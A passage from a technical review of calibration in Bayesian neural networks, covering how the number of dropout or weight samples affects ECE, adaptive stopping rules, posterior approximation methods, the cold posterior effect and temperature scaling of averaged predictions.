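In image classification, the number of dropout passes often makes little difference to ECE. *CLUE* (2025), which proposes a training method that pushes a network's uncertainty towards its actual error, reports these figures:

| Dataset | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
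| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rounding hides any change smaller than about a percentage point, and networks with ordinary training might behave differently. Still, the ImageNet row is a good example of a badly calibrated limit, because 20 passes leave the error at 22 points and there is no reason to expect 2,000 to do better. The paper's explanation for the flat results is that a single pass already gives a full set of class probabilities. This explanation is incomplete, since single passes could still disagree strongly with each other. The flat rows suggest that V was small in these networks.

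*Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* reports that going from 5 to 30 passes improved the labelling of 3D scans, most at high dropout rates, where the passes disagree more. It also reports a lower log loss and slightly higher entropy with more passes, as one would expect if averaging reduces overconfidence.

The deepfake detectors of Gardoș are an example of ECE rising with T:

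| T | ECE, ResNet-18 | Brier, ResNet-18 | ECE, EfficientNet-B4 | Brier, EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.041 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.128 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.012 |

The EfficientNet column looks like a 1/T curve with some noise. The ResNet-18 column does not, because its ECE rises more between 20 and 50 passes than between 5 and 20, even though little sampling error should remain after 20 passes. ECE rises and the Brier score falls overall for both models, as expected, but the ResNet-18 figures are too erratic to support further conclusions.

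For variational networks, which learn a mean and a spread for every weight, published comparisons are usually between no sampling and many samples. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) compares the prediction from the mean weights with the average of 64 samples. ECE fell from 15.2% to 2.1% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 and from 3.5% to 2.2% for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. For a 110-layer network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it fell only from 5.3% to 4.9%. The standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.3 points, so even the last difference may be real. These pairs don't show how ECE changes with the number of samples T, because the mean weights are not a random sample and can give more or less confident predictions than one.

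Regression needs more samples because a network that predicts a single number gives no spread in one pass, so the spread has to be estimated from differences between passes. In *CLUE*, the log loss for predicting New York taxi fares fell from 4.48 with 5 passes to 1.89 with 50. Intervals need even more samples because they depend on rare values. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so 25 samples contain on average less than one value in each. *Beyond Car Sharing* (2026) tested a Bayesian network for a system that pools computing power from vehicles. At the most volatile sites, the coverage of the 95% intervals varied across sites and repeated draws by 14.3 points with 25 samples and by 1.9 points with 1,000. The system's decisions about which jobs to accept were already stable with 100 samples.

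### Variation between repeated evaluations

Evaluating the same trained network twice with new random draws gives slightly different scores. If the sampled probabilities for one input have variance v, the average of T samples has a standard deviation of √(v/T). If every input gets its own draws, these errors are independent and largely cancel over a test set. The mean probability over n inputs then has a standard deviation of √(V/(nT)), where V is the average of v over the inputs. With V = 0.02, T = 20 and n = 1,000, that is 0.1 percentage points.

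Retraining the network can change the scores far more than redrawing the dropout samples. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, tested classifiers of brain-tumour scans on 1,112 images with 20 dropout passes. If V was no more than 0.02, new draws alone would move the mean probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Over five training runs, the ECE ranged from 6.4% to 8.1% for a vision transformer and from 6.8% to 7.7% for a 50-layer convolutional network. Repeating only the random draws would therefore understate the uncertainty in the scores.

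The draws matter more when all inputs share them. A deep ensemble applies the same T networks to the whole test set, and so does a Bayesian network that stores its weight samples. If one of those networks is unusually confident, it affects many images at once, and averaging over a larger test set does not remove the effect. In the worst case, when the errors on all inputs are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the mean is √(V/T), or 3.2 points in the example above instead of 0.1.

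Two tables in Gardoș's study differ by more than random draws can easily explain. With 20 passes, ResNet-18 has an ECE of 13.9% and an accuracy of 92.7% in one table, but 11.5% and 94.8% in the other. The highest variance reported for this network is 0.0041, so with separate draws for each image, the mean probability over 20 passes and 600 images should vary by about 0.06 percentage points. The study also reports a small variance at a dropout rate of zero, where all passes should be identical. Something other than dropout seems to have varied between passes, which is another reason to give little weight to the erratic ResNet-18 column.

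### Stopping when the leading class is clear

With a fixed T, an obvious image gets as much computation as a difficult one. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) propose a rule that chooses the number of samples separately for each input. The rule uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that have a chosen probability, here at least 95%, of all containing the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals don't work for this because each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so someone who checks after every draw and stops at a convenient moment will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

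The rule for choosing a class works as follows:

1. Draw a weight sample, compute its class probabilities and update the running average.
2. For each class, compute an interval for its probability in the average over infinitely many samples.
3. Narrow the intervals by keeping only the part that overlaps with all the earlier ones, and by using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. If the upper limits of all the other classes add up to 0.3, this class must have at least 0.7.
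4. Stop if the lower limit of the leading class is above the upper limit of every other class.
5. If this has not happened by a maximum number of samples, return the current leader and mark the input as unresolved.

In a simulated example, 13 samples were enough to show clearly that a class with a true average of 0.75 ranked first. When the top two classes had true averages of 0.46 and 0.44, 400 samples were not enough to tell which was higher. Halving the gap between the top two classes roughly quadruples the number of samples needed.

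Denoodt and Hess tested the rule on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images. They used an 18-layer network and approximated the posterior with a normal distribution around its trained weights. They set the maximum at 200 samples. Because computing the intervals takes time, they checked them at only eight points, starting at 16 samples. They used a separate average of 1,000 samples as the reference.

| Samples per image | Agreement with the reference | Time per image |
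|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 s |
| 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 s |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 s |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 99.8% | 0.253 s |

The smallest fixed number of samples with the same agreement was 136, so the adaptive rule used about a third as many on average and took less than half the time. The median image took 24 samples. The paper also reports an upper quartile of 183, which can't be right, because the mean would then be above 57 even if the other images took only 16 samples each. The rule resolved 89.9% of the images, and its only two disagreements with the reference were among the 101 unresolved images, where the reference itself may have the wrong leader. A user who can accept 98.4% agreement would do better with a fixed 30 samples, which takes half as long as the adaptive rule.

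For each image, the rule is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of stopping on a class other than the full average's top class. This guarantee does not cover agreement with the labels. The network classified about 79% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, so a rule that always matched the full average would still be wrong on roughly one image in five.

The class rule also doesn't guarantee an accurate confidence. It can stop when the leading class's interval runs from 0.55 to 0.85, as long as every other class is below 0.55. It is also more likely to stop early when the samples so far happen to favor the leading class, so its confidences are probably slightly too high. Denoodt and Hess describe two other rules that suit calibration better. One stops when every class probability is within a chosen distance ε of the full average, and the other stops when it is clear whether any class reaches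 a threshold such as 0.9. The second would suit the hospital that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. Their experiments cover only the class rule and report agreement, so anyone who uses adaptive sampling for its confidences should measure the ECE of the stopped predictions.

### Computing cost

Each weight sample normally requires one more pass through the network, which takes about 4 milliseconds per image in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Özdemir and colleagues divided the s samples among p graphics processors during training, so each processor handled s/p samples. This reduces the waiting time and the memory needed on each processor, but not the total computation. The same division works at prediction time.

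The time added by extra samples also depends on which layers use dropout. If only the last layers use it, the earlier layers give the same output every time and need to run only once. Sharma's classifiers have dropout in their final layers, so they could use this shortcut. In *CLUE*, raising the number of passes from 1 to 20 lengthened ImageNet training by only about 10%, presumably because most of the network did not run again for each pass.

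### Choosing and reporting T

A common way to choose the number of samples, T, is to raise it until the results stop changing. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), for instance, looked for the number of dropout passes beyond which its average uncertainty estimates changed little. This is reasonable for averages over a dataset, but an average can stop changing at a much smaller T than the confidence for a particular patient does.

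A more direct method is to use the formulas above with an estimate of V from a pilot run on validation data, with perhaps 20 samples per input (dividing by T − 1, not T, when computing each variance). Keeping the excess deviation below δ then requires T to be at least 2V/δ, which is 20 samples when V = 0.02 and δ = 0.002. Estimating the confidence for a single input takes far more. If one patient's sampled probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, estimating their average to within 0.02 with 95% probability takes about 384 samples. So 20 samples may be plenty for measuring calibration over a test set but far too few for deciding whether this patient's confidence is above a 0.9 threshold.

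The pilot run also helps to compare methods that use different numbers of samples. For two classes, subtracting V/T from the squared error and 2V/T from the deviation score estimates what each method would score with unlimited samples. ECE has no simple correction, so a fair comparison needs either equal T or T large enough that doubling it makes no important difference.

ECE is a poor basis for choosing T, because it can be low at a small T even when the prediction is underconfident in the limit of many samples. It is better to choose T based on precision and compute, then correct the averaged prediction if it is miscalibrated. The correction should use the same T as the final system, since changing T changes the confidences.

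A paper should state the number of samples T, whether all inputs shared the same weight samples, and the scores at one larger value of T. It should report the spread over repeated draws separately from the spread over training runs. If it uses adaptive sampling, it should also state the stopping rule, the maximum and average number of samples, and the share of unresolved inputs, whose predictions have no guarantee.

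## Methods of drawing weight samples and their effect on calibration

Drawing more weight samples cannot correct the width of the distribution they come from. The averaged prediction tends to be overconfident if that distribution is too narrow and underconfident if it is too wide. Practical methods differ mainly in what sets this width.

| Method | One weight sample | Main cost before prediction | Usual effect on confidence |
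|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random units switched off | None beyond dropout training | Depends on the dropout rate |
| Gaussian variational inference | Learned noise added to every weight | Twice as many numbers to train | Often too low on familiar inputs |
| Laplace approximation | Draw from a normal distribution around the trained weights | Measuring the curvature of the loss | Too low unless the network is linearised |
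| SWAG | Draw from a normal distribution fitted to late training steps | Some extra training | Depends on the learning rate |
| Stochastic-gradient Markov chain | Weights saved during noisy training | Long training, one stored network per sample | Too low if the steps are large |
| Stochastic depth | Random blocks of layers skipped | Fine-tuning, if the network was trained without it | Depends on the share skipped |

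### Dropout as variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The distance to an unknown posterior cannot be computed, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)).

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the training data under weights drawn from q, and it pulls q towards weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior and stops q from collapsing onto a single set of weights.

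In Monte Carlo dropout, q keeps a unit's outgoing weights at their trained values with probability 1 − d and sets them to zero with probability d, the dropout rate. Each step of ordinary dropout training draws one such sample and lowers its loss, which raises the first term. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, replaces the second term. This substitution is loose because, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, the divergence between a distribution with finitely many possible values and a continuous prior is not well defined.

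Training adjusts the weights but not d. A weight with trained value m has a mean of (1 − d)m and a standard deviation of |m|√(d(1 − d)) across passes, so the ratio of the two is

√(d / (1 − d)).

This ratio is 0.33 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5, regardless of the number of training images. Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for the dropout variance therefore does not include the amount of data.

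Users therefore have to tune the dropout rate. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, used three search algorithms to tune it along with other settings, such as the number of hidden units. On an artificial dataset of points in two circles, ECE fell from 7.2% to between 3.4% and 3.7% at the lowest noise level, and from 9.5% to between 4.5% and 8.2% at the highest, depending on the algorithm. Some of the improvement came from a penalty on entropy that the method also added to the loss, which alone lowered ECE from 7.2% to 5.4% at the lowest noise level. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test set of 200 points, and chance can add several percentage points to an ECE measured on so few.

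Searching for a dropout rate requires a new training run for each rate tested. Asgharnezhad and colleagues mention a variant of dropout that avoids this by learning the rate through gradient descent, along with the weights. It replaces each on-off switch with a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, so that the loss has a gradient with respect to the rate. The objective must also reward randomness, because a network usually fits its training data best with every unit on, and fitting the data alone would push the rate towards zero.

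### Gaussian variational inference

Here q gives each weight its own normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, as in the variational networks of Shen and colleagues. To sample the weights, one draws a separate ε from a standard normal distribution for each weight and sets w = μ + σε.

The usual form of variational inference, called mean-field, treats the weights as independent, which can make the variance of a prediction too large even when the variance of each weight is too small. Suppose a prediction depends on the sum of two weights. Each has a prior variance of 1, and the training data provide a measurement of the sum with an error variance of 0.01. In the true posterior, each weight has a variance of about 0.50, but their errors almost cancel, so the sum has a variance of only 0.010. The best independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.0099,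 about 50 times too small. Because independent errors don't cancel in this way, the sum gets a variance of 0.020, twice the correct value. If the prediction depended on the sum of 100 such weights, its variance would be 99 times too large.

Mean-field inference can therefore greatly underestimate the variance of the weights while overestimating the variance of predictions. For an unfamiliar input whose prediction depends on the difference between the two weights, it instead underestimates the variance of the prediction. The true variance of that difference is 2, but the approximation still gives 0.020. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites other work from 2026 that found mean-field methods can overestimate the variance of predictions.

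### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and treats its weights ŵ as a peak of the posterior. The log posterior is roughly quadratic near the peak, so the method approximates the posterior as a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the loss. The sampled weights therefore vary more in directions where the loss is flatter. The method needs no retraining, but H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹² entries for a million weights. Practical versions keep only the diagonal, as Cheng and colleagues do, or apply the method only to the last layer.

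Sampling from this distribution and running the real network often gives poor predictions, because the curvature at one point is a poor guide to the loss further away. For example, suppose a network's output is w₁ × w₂ and training gives weights (1, 1), so the output is 1. Moving to (1 + s, 1 − s) changes the output to 1 − s², which barely differs from 1 when s is small. The standard curvature estimate is therefore zero in that direction, and only the prior limits the spread. But at s = 1 the output is 0, and the network no longer fits the data. With a prior variance of 1, that point is 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, and about one draw in six lands at least that far away. Averaging over such draws lowers accuracy and confidence.

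Linearising the network removes this problem. It replaces the logits f(x, w) with their first-order expansion around the trained weights,

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ),

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. In the example, the linearised output stays at 1 however far a draw moves along that line, which is what the curvature estimate assumed. The logits now also have a normal distribution, with mean f(x, ŵ) and covariance J H⁻¹ Jᵀ. For ten classes, one can draw ten logits directly instead of a million weights, apply the softmax to each draw and average. The main cost is computing J for each input, and additional samples are then almost free.

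### SWAG and stochastic-gradient Markov chains

SWAG fits a normal distribution to weights recorded at intervals while training continues at a fairly high learning rate. The spread of its samples reflects how far the weights move during training, so it depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the data. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports that on a small dataset of Boston house prices, SWAG had a slightly lower prediction error than a nearly exact sampler but a much worse log-likelihood. Since SWAG's average predictions were good, the poor log-likelihood probably came from its estimates of the uncertainty around them.

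Stochastic-gradient Markov chain methods don't fit a distribution. They add noise to training so that it keeps moving among plausible weights instead of settling on one set. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, describe a version with these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of training data.
2. Update the momentum: shrink it slightly, subtract the gradient and add random noise of a prescribed size.
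3. Move the weights in the direction of the momentum.
4. Gradually reduce the step size, and save the weights as one sample when it gets close to zero. Then start again with large steps.

Without the noise and with a constant step size, this method is essentially ordinary training with momentum. Adding the noise would make it visit sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability if the steps were infinitely small. In practice, the steps have a finite size, and estimating the gradient from a small batch adds another error. Izmailov and colleagues expect both errors to spread the samples too widely, since these methods usually omit the accept-or-reject step that would correct for them.

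### Stochastic depth

In a residual network, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. Stochastic depth skips random blocks during training, and Müller and colleagues keep it on at prediction time. For each block they draw b = 1 with probability p and b = 0 otherwise, and compute

output = input + b × correction / p.

A weight sample is a choice of which blocks to use. The skip probability sets the spread of the samples, as the dropout rate does, but each random choice affects all the weights in a block. Skipping a block doesn't save time, because the algorithm computes the block's correction before multiplying it by zero.

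They compared the method with Monte Carlo dropout on three networks that locate and label objects in photographs. Stochastic depth had a lower ECE on two of them (0.035 against 0.060, and 0.073 against 0.088) and a higher one on the third (0.247 against 0.213). These figures are for each method's best configuration, and on two of the networks the configurations differ in the layers affected, the drop rate and the threshold for counting a detection. The comparison of 0.073 with 0.088 is the cleanest because all these settings were the same. In that comparison, stochastic depth improved ECE, but detection accuracy fell from 0.484 to 0.463 and the Brier score was worse, so the evidence that it gives better probabilities is weak.

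### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

If the distortions above were the main cause of miscalibration, a sampler without them should be well calibrated. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps using the gradient over the whole training set, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error introduced by the finite step size. It produces samples from the exact posterior if run for long enough.

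Their main experiment used a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and shifts). They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, or 720 in total. Each sample took 70,248 gradient computations over the full training set and about an hour on 512 specialised processors. The whole run took as much computation as 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks. They aimed to study the posterior, not to propose a practical method.

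Researchers cannot prove that such chains have converged, but they can check whether the chains agree. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a standard measure of disagreement between chains was below 1.1, where 1 means that separate chains vary no more than a single one does. Some individual weights differed strongly between chains, but this matters less for calibration because different weights can give the same predictions.

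Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for the ensemble, 86.5% for mean-field variational inference and 83.4% for a single network. The best stochastic-gradient sampler matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's accuracy. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble, mean-field variational inference and the basic stochastic-gradient sampler on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB film reviews.

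Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had no clear advantage in calibration over the other averaging methods. The single network had the worst ECE. The averaging methods had similar ECEs, though variational inference did particularly well on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, every averaging method was underconfident, and the ensemble and the variational network were the best calibrated. Individual samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could still be very confident, and for some test images the probability of the true class jumped between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one sample to another. In terms of the deviation formula, the samples disagreed by more than was needed to cancel their overconfidence, so their average was underconfident.

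The results on corrupted images were worse. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. Average accuracy was 70.9% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 71.0% for a single ordinary network, but 75.4% for variational inference, 77.0% for the ensemble and 78.8% for the simplest stochastic-gradient sampler. ECE varied by type of corruption, and no method was consistently best. Individual posterior samples were less robust than ordinarily trained networks, and averaging did not make up the difference.

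### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had reported that the posterior itself gives poor predictions and that concentrating it artificially improves them. They sampled from

p_κ(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/κ),

where κ is the posterior temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to κ = 1, and a cold posterior has κ below 1. With κ = 0.1, every training example counts ten times, and the variance of a normal prior shrinks to a tenth. This differs from temperature scaling, which changes the final confidences, because κ changes which weights the sampler draws.

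Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and they give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The averaged probability of A is 0.66. Cooling the posterior to κ = 0.1 raises the first set's probability to 0.98 and the average to 0.89. Cooling makes the samples more alike and, in this case, the prediction more confident.

For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss improved markedly once the temperature κ was below 0.1, and the benefit lasted down to κ = 0.0001. Lowering κ also improved ECE and the Brier score. At κ = 1, the average over samples was worse than a single ordinary network. A text classifier for film reviews did best with κ between about 0.01 and 0.2.

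Earlier researchers had often used cold posteriors, sometimes without meaning to. Wenzel and colleagues traced one published case to a programming mistake and another to an accidental change of temperature. In variational inference, several groups had multiplied the divergence from the prior by a factor between 0.00001 and 0.5, which has a similar effect. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that worked well at κ = 1.

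### Data augmentation and curated labels

Much of the effect seems to come from data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original CIFAR-10 code at temperatures κ = 1 and κ = 0.1. With augmentation, cooling raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% and lowered the log loss from 0.38 to 0.28. Without augmentation, cooling reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2% and raised the log loss from 0.40 to 0.48. Changing the network's type of normalisation did not change this pattern. On film reviews, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had its best accuracy and log-likelihood at κ = 1.

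The likely mechanism is that augmentation gives the data too little weight in the likelihood. If each photograph has ten altered versions and each training step uses one at random, the photograph contributes, on average, the mean of ten log-likelihoods, whereas ten separate observations would contribute their sum. The posterior is therefore too wide, and cooling narrows it. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) credit an earlier study with showing that this underweighting leads directly to underfitting.

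Augmentation does not explain the whole effect. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller effect without it. The best temperature raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.4% to 92.8% with augmentation and from 89.1% to 89.9% without. The gain without augmentation is about two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the rerun by Izmailov and colleagues, who tried only κ = 0.1, whereas Ng and colleagues chose among nine temperatures. Ng and colleagues also cite work in which the effect persisted under a version of augmentation designed to have a proper likelihood.

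Another explanation is that curated benchmarks have cleaner labels than the model's likelihood assumes. The creators of CIFAR-10 selected images with clear labels, and such selection often requires several people to agree. If three independent labellers each have a 70% chance of calling a picture a cat, all three do so with probability 0.7³, or 34%. If p is the probability that one labeller chooses a given label, the correct likelihood for a label that all three chose is p³. A model that uses p overestimates the label noise, and cooling to κ = 1/3 would correct the likelihood.

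The logic is sound, but it predicts a cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 with or without augmentation, and the evidence for the effect without augmentation is weak. Selected image labels also can't explain results in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors performed better on a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 runs per temperature. Performance was measured by game score, so this result is not evidence about calibration.

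### The prior and underfitting

A poor prior matters most when there is little data to override it. Marek and colleagues cite a study in which the cold posterior effect grew as the training set shrank, as one would expect if the usual normal prior were wrong. In a large comparison of priors, summarised by Ng and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues found that κ = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood under priors with heavy tails, which allow occasional large weights. These priors therefore removed the cold posterior effect, but the resulting posteriors still tended to predict worse than cold ones with a normal prior.

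In other experiments, the shape of the prior hardly mattered. On film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues measured ECEs of 2.9%, 2.5% and 2.4% with three different priors. Cheng and colleagues tried four priors on three image datasets and saw little effect on accuracy, calibration or the best temperature. They kept each prior's settings fixed, so their experiment compares shapes but not widths.

Marek and colleagues varied the width of the normal prior. At κ = 1, the posterior had low confidence on the CIFAR-10 training images whatever the width, even though a wide prior generates large weights and therefore very confident networks. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior had only 10% confidence, the level of a uniform guess among ten classes.

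They therefore designed a prior that acts on the predictions instead of the weights. For each training image, it adds

Σₖ (α − 1) max(log pₖ, v)

to the log posterior, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. With α below 1, the prior favours predictions that give some classes very little probability. The floor v, for example −10, is necessary because the sum would otherwise grow without limit as a probability approached zero, and the weights would run off to infinity.

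At κ = 1, this prior produced most of the accuracy gain that cooling produces. With augmentation, single-sample accuracy on the training images rose from 88% to 99%, and the test accuracy of the averaged prediction rose from 89% to almost 94%. Its strongest versions worked only if sampling started from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

With a floor of −50, the log-likelihood on test images got worse as accuracy improved. Single samples gave the true class a probability below 0.00005 on almost 10% of test images, while samples from the cold posterior never did. Most of the experiments averaged only eight samples, so a mistake shared by all eight greatly lowered the log-likelihood. The new prior needed about 200 samples to reach a log-likelihood that the cold posterior reached with about 20. A confident prior can thus replace a cold posterior only when users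 care about accuracy alone or can draw many samples.

Underfitting appears to be the common factor in these results. Marek and colleagues cite a proof that wherever cooling improves predictions, the posterior at κ = 1 underfits the training data. Augmentation, selected labels and a poor prior can each cause this underfitting, so the explanations don't exclude each other.

A bad approximation to the posterior can also produce a cold posterior effect. Cheng and colleagues compared several approximation methods at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001, all without data augmentation. Mean-field variational inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the results for the Laplace approximation varied. The calculation with two weights suggests that mean-field inference shows the effect because it can make predictions on familiar inputs vary too much between samples, and cooling reduces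 that variation. A cold posterior effect in a variational network may therefore not be evidence about the exact posterior.

### Underconfident averages as an explanation

Rahaman and Thiery suspected that cold posteriors help because averaging over samples makes predictions underconfident. Cooling reduces the disagreement between samples, and the deviation formula implies that this moves the averaged prediction's score up towards overconfidence. If the averaged prediction was underconfident to begin with, this improves its calibration.

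Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that cooling corrects low confidence. Marek and colleagues found that posteriors at κ = 1 had low confidence, and Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling improved ECE. For film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling below κ = 1 slightly improved ECE but not accuracy or log-likelihood.

But underconfidence cannot explain the gain in accuracy. Cooling with augmentation raised accuracy by 3.6 points in one study and 4.4 in another, while raising all confidences by a common rule leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Averaging is also only part of the reason for the low confidence. Single samples at κ = 1 misclassified about 12% of the training images, so they were already underfitting before averaging.

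Underconfidence also occurs without a cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues found that the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues was underconfident at κ = 1, yet cooling it to κ = 0.1 worsened the log loss. Ng and colleagues report that Fortuin and colleagues found that warmer posteriors tended to have lower ECE, the opposite of what the suggestion predicts. Underconfident averages may account for part of the improvement in ECE and log loss, but they are not the main cause of the cold posterior effect.

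A direct test would be to apply temperature scaling to the averaged predictions of both the κ = 1 posterior and a cold posterior, then compare their log losses. Any remaining difference would have to come from better predictions rather than a better overall level of confidence.

### Calibration as evidence about the posterior

Good calibration does not show that a method samples the posterior accurately. Izmailov and colleagues measured how far each method's class probabilities on CIFAR-10 were from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The distance was 0.136 for variational inference, 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.099 for the closest stochastic-gradient sampler. One Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain was 0.074 away from the other two combined. Variational inference was the least faithful of the averaging methods, yet it and the ensemble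 were the best calibrated. (The paper's text puts the ensemble closer to the reference than two of the stochastic-gradient samplers, but its table has them at 0.109 and 0.110, slightly ahead of the ensemble.)

Poor calibration can come from the model rather than the sampler. Even the exact posterior can be miscalibrated if the prior or likelihood is bad, and a narrower approximation can correct this by accident. The underconfidence of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10 could come from the model or from chains that had not fully converged, and ECE cannot distinguish the two.

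Artificial data can show how much miscalibration comes from the sampler. One draws weights from the prior, generates labels with that network, runs the sampler on the resulting data, and repeats this for many draws. Because the model is correct by construction, exact sampling must be calibrated on average, and any miscalibration beyond chance and the effect of a finite T comes from the sampler. Wenzel and colleagues did a related check with small networks and data generated from the prior, and found that both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted best at κ = 1. This is good evidence that their sampler works at that scale, though larger networks trained on photographs may be harder to sample.

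Even on artificial data, calibration alone is not enough to judge a sampler. A sampler that ignored the training data and drew its weights from the prior would be perfectly calibrated on average, like the screening model that always reported 90%. Its expected log loss would be higher, however, because when the model is correct, the exact posterior average has the lowest expected log loss of any prediction based on the same data.

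## Correcting an averaged prediction with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence a model gives with a single number, τ. It raises each class probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

scaled pₖ = pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

A τ above 1 lowers confidence, and a τ below 1 raises it. With τ = 2, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. With τ = 0.5, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

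For a single network, most papers divide the logits by τ before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this gives the same result as raising the softmax probabilities to the power 1/τ and renormalizing. The second method suits an averaged prediction, which is a mean of probabilities and has no logits of its own.

Temperature scaling can't change a single network's predicted class, and so can't change its accuracy, because the largest probability is still the largest after all of them are raised to the same positive power. With more than two classes, though, it can change how different inputs rank by confidence. With τ = 0.5, the confidence of the prediction (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) rises from 0.5 to 0.51, while that of (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) rises from 0.45 to 0.57 and becomes the higher of the two. A hospital that sends its least confident cases to a doctor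 might then send different patients.

### Fitting τ

The usual way to choose τ is to minimise the log loss on labelled data held out from training. The network's weights stay fixed, so this requires only computing the predictions once and searching over one number. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss is a convex function of 1/τ, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. At the best τ, the log loss on the held-out data equals the mean entropy of the scaled predictions, which is the loss one would expect if the predicted probabilities were correct. An alternative is to choose the τ at which mean confidence equals accuracy, so that the signed gap between them is zero.

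The fit breaks down if the model classifies every held-out input correctly, which can easily happen by chance when the held-out set is small and the model is accurate. The log loss then keeps falling as τ approaches 0, and all confidences go to 1. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to forbid values of τ below 1, which is a bad idea for averaged predictions because they are often underconfident and need a τ below 1. The other is to smooth the fit slightly, which doesn't have this drawback.

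### Scaling before or after averaging

With several weight samples, one can apply τ before or after averaging their predictions. Applying it before averaging allows either a separate τ fitted to each sample or one shared τ chosen to minimize the log loss of the average. The third option, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate, is to average first and apply τ to the result.

The earlier example of three weight samples with independent mistakes shows how much the choice can matter. Each sample is right on 80% of inputs in a two-class problem. Suppose now that each always reports a confidence of 0.9, so each is overconfident by ten points. Fitting τ by log loss on unlimited held-out data gives these results:

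| Correction | τ | Confidence when all three agree | Confidence when two outvote one | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.900 | 0.63 | 12.4% |
| Separate τ for each sample | 1.58 | 0.800 | 0.60 | 19.2% |
| One shared τ | 0.51 | 0.987 | 0.66 | 6.7% |
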